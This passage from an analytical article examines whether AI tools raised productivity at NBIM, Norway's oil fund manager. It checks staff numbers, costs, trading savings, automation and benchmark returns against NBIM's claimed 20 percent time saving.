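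The halt in staff growth in 2025 is easier to connect with AI. NBIM had added an average of 52 people a year in 2023 and 2024. At that pace it would have ended 2025 with 728 employees, 50 more than it actually had. Those 50 jobs are a little over a third of the 135 full-time jobs that the 213,000 hours represent. But NBIM may have been ready to stop expanding anyway. The transfer from the central bank could happen only once, and Tangen spoke of the expansion as already done.

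### Assets per employee

The value of the fund per employee rose 44 percent between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025. This growth came mainly from the stock market, so it does not show that NBIM's staff became more productive. The fund grew by 8,839 billion kroner over the period. Investment returns accounted for 7,087 billion of this, or 80 percent, according to the yearly figures in the annual report. The government paid in 1,447 billion, and a weaker krone added 326 billion. Management fees reduced the total by about 21 billion.

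The staff's work also explains little of the fund's returns. The fund slightly underperformed its benchmark index in each of the three years, so a fund that matched the index without any AI would have grown a little more.

In the first quarter of 2026 the fund lost 1,270 billion kroner. Assets per employee fell by 6 percent that quarter and rose by 13 percent in the second. Nothing suggests that the quality of NBIM employees' work changed in the same way. By the end of September the fund had shrunk again, to 22,014 billion kroner, according to NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* ("Negative return for the oil fund in the third quarter", 2026).

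The number of companies held per employee gives the opposite result. The number of companies in which the fund held shares fell from 8,659 at the end of 2024 to 7,201 a year later, mainly because the benchmark index had changed. The ratio therefore fell 17 percent, from 12.8 to 10.6, in the year when staff reported their 20 percent gain. It is no better as a measure of productivity, since a bond trader or a lawyer does not have a fixed share of companies to look after.

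### Management costs

Internal management costs, which exclude fees to external fund managers, fell from 3.0 basis points of the fund's value in 2022 to 2.3 in 2025, but rose in kroner. They were roughly 3,700 million kroner in 2022, calculated as 3.0 basis points of a fund worth about 12,400 billion kroner. The items in the annual report add up to 4,294 million kroner for 2024 and 4,599 million for 2025.

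That is an increase of about 24 percent in three years. Part of the increase comes from a change in how NBIM records performance pay, which added 235 million kroner in 2025. Without that change, the increase is 17 or 18 percent, almost the same as the growth in staff. The ratio fell because the fund grew much faster than its costs. If the fund had stayed at its 2022 size, its 2025 costs would have come to 3.7 basis points.

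The fund also had low costs long before its staff had chatbots. CEM Benchmarking, which compares investors' costs for the finance ministry, puts the fund's costs at 11 to 19 basis points below those of similar funds since 2012.

NBIM's internal costs have grown more slowly since it stopped expanding. Excluding the accounting change, they rose by less than 2 percent in 2025. In the first half of 2026 the total management fee rose by 21 percent from a year earlier, to 4,830 million kroner, but external managers' fees accounted for 790 million of the 831 million increase. Internal costs rose by 2 percent, from 2,175 to 2,215 million. Exchange rates complicate the comparison, because NBIM pays more than three quarters of its costs in foreign currency and the krone strengthened.

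Personnel cost about 3.3 million kroner per employee in 2025, again without the accounting change. At that rate, if NBIM turned the claimed saving into job cuts, cutting the equivalent 135 jobs would save around 450 million kroner a year, or a tenth of internal costs. No cut of that size appears in the accounts, and none would be expected if NBIM keeps the people and gives them other work. The estimate would be lower if the 20 percent covers only AI-assisted work, as the annual report's phrase "when using AI tools" may also imply.

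### Two figures for cheaper trading

NBIM attributes its largest financial gains from AI to trading. When an investor this large buys a share, its orders can push up the price before it has finished buying. NBIM estimates this indirect cost from how far prices move between the start and completion of a trade. Commissions and transaction taxes are additional, direct costs.

In May 2026 Tangen told the Storting that NBIM had cut the fund's trading costs by 30 percent, or 4.8 billion kroner, between 2023 and 2025. He called AI "a significant component" of the measures behind the reduction. In its closing report on the same period, NBIM also gives a reduction of about 30 percent, but puts it at 5.8 billion kroner. The two amounts imply starting costs of 16 billion and about 19 billion kroner.

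The annual report offers a partial explanation. In it, NBIM estimates the indirect costs of its internal share trading at 16.0 billion kroner in 2024 and 14.5 billion in 2025. The larger saving is consistent with costs falling 29 percent, from 20.3 billion to the 2025 estimate of 14.5 billion. The smaller saving is exactly 30 percent of 16.0 billion, so someone may have calculated it from the 2024 estimate. This is a guess, because neither Tangen's speech nor the closing report contains the calculation. Until NBIM explains the difference, it is safer to quote both amounts.

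Both figures also exclude direct transaction costs, which rose from 6.1 billion kroner in 2024 to 7.7 billion in 2025, slightly more than offsetting that year's fall in indirect costs. About 1 billion of the 2025 amount came from purchases and sales of property and renewable energy. NBIM also traded more in 2025, so its costs relative to the amount traded could have fallen even though total transaction costs were roughly flat.

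It is unclear how much of the saving is due to AI. NBIM reorganised its share-trading teams in 2023, worked to trade less, made more use of large block trades and strengthened its relationships with brokers. It also attributes some of the saving to better market conditions.

The best clue is a pilot project that NBIM started in August 2023, which uses AI to predict changes in the benchmark index so the fund can prepare its trades. In May 2025 Tangen put the project's savings at "several hundred million kroner". Even 900 million would be only 16 percent of the 5.8 billion, or 19 percent of the 4.8 billion, though the savings may have grown in the following months.

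Whatever the exact amount, cheaper trading could easily be worth more to the fund than all the staff time in the survey. The pilot's savings alone may be comparable to the 450 million kroner that 135 jobs would cost. But the savings are not evidence for the 20 percent figure, because a model that predicts index changes can save the fund money without saving traders time.

### Meetings, automated trades and manual work

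Tangen answers those looking for job cuts by saying that AI helps people do their jobs better. He told the Storting in 2026 that NBIM now meets more companies and makes better decisions. NBIM held 9,413 company meetings in 2023-2025, an average of 3,138 a year, but the closing report doesn't break the total down by year, so it doesn't show whether the number rose. NBIM held another 2,058 in the first half of 2026. At that rate it would hold more than 4,100 in the full year, a large increase, but meetings may cluster in the spring, when most companies hold their annual general meetings. A higher count also would not show whether the meetings led to better investments.

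The share of transactions that NBIM processes without manual work rose from 97.7 percent in 2022 to 98.1 percent in 2025. NBIM settled about 473,000 trades a year, so the increase of 0.4 percentage points spared its staff roughly 1,900 manual cases annually. If each took an hour, that would be less than 1 percent of the 213,000 hours. Ordinary software had automated nearly all of this work before NBIM adopted AI assistants, so there was little left to gain.

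Quality seems to have held up, at least in operations. NBIM recorded 178 unwanted incidents in 2025, compared with 175 the year before, and most had no financial consequences. However, a count of incidents would not reveal poor analysis or badly chosen shares.

NBIM has set a more ambitious goal for 2026-2028, to "cut manual processes in half". It does not define a manual process in the plan or give the number it started with. NBIM could therefore reach the target by automating many small routines that take a few minutes a month, while a handful of large ones still took up most of employees' time. Progress would be much harder to exaggerate if NBIM recorded the hours spent on manual work before and after. With such a baseline, the target could become the first of NBIM's AI goals that outsiders can check without relying on a staff survey.

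### Returns against the benchmark

The fund exists to earn money, so if AI improves its decisions, its return relative to its benchmark should eventually rise. So far, the relative return has been lower in 2023–2025, the years in which NBIM adopted AI throughout the organisation. The fund beat its benchmark by 0.75 percentage points in 2021 and 0.87 in 2022, then fell short by 0.18 points in 2023, 0.45 in 2024 and 0.28 in 2025.

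The fund trailed its benchmark mainly because of real estate, so it would be wrong to blame AI. In 2025 real estate reduced the fund's relative return by 0.46 percentage points, while the rest of the fund beat the benchmark. NBIM points to higher interest rates and structural changes in the property market. It had bought many of its offices and shops long before its staff started using Claude.

The recovery in 2026 is equally poor evidence in AI's favour. In the first half of the year the fund beat the benchmark by 0.22 points, worth 45 billion kroner, and its share investments contributed the most. According to Jornal Económico's *Noruega* (2026), it lost most of that lead in the third quarter, when it fell 0.18 points behind the benchmark.

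A saving in staff time would be too small to see in these amounts. The 450 million kroner that 135 jobs would cost is about 0.2 basis points of the fund, while the shortfall in 2025 was 28 basis points.

A fairer test would cover only the shares that NBIM's own portfolio managers pick, since they use AI to research companies and prepare for meetings. Their choices reduced the fund's relative return by an average of 2 basis points a year in 2023-2025, while external managers added 6. But NBIM expects the effect of its own managers' choices to vary by about 10 basis points from year to year, so a result of minus 2 can't be distinguished from luck.

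The same variation would also make a real improvement hard to detect. If AI improved the managers' choices by 5 basis points a year, the gain would be worth more than 10 billion kroner annually at the fund's present size. By the usual statistical standard, it would take about 16 years of results to distinguish that gain from chance ((2 × 10 ÷ 5)² = 16).
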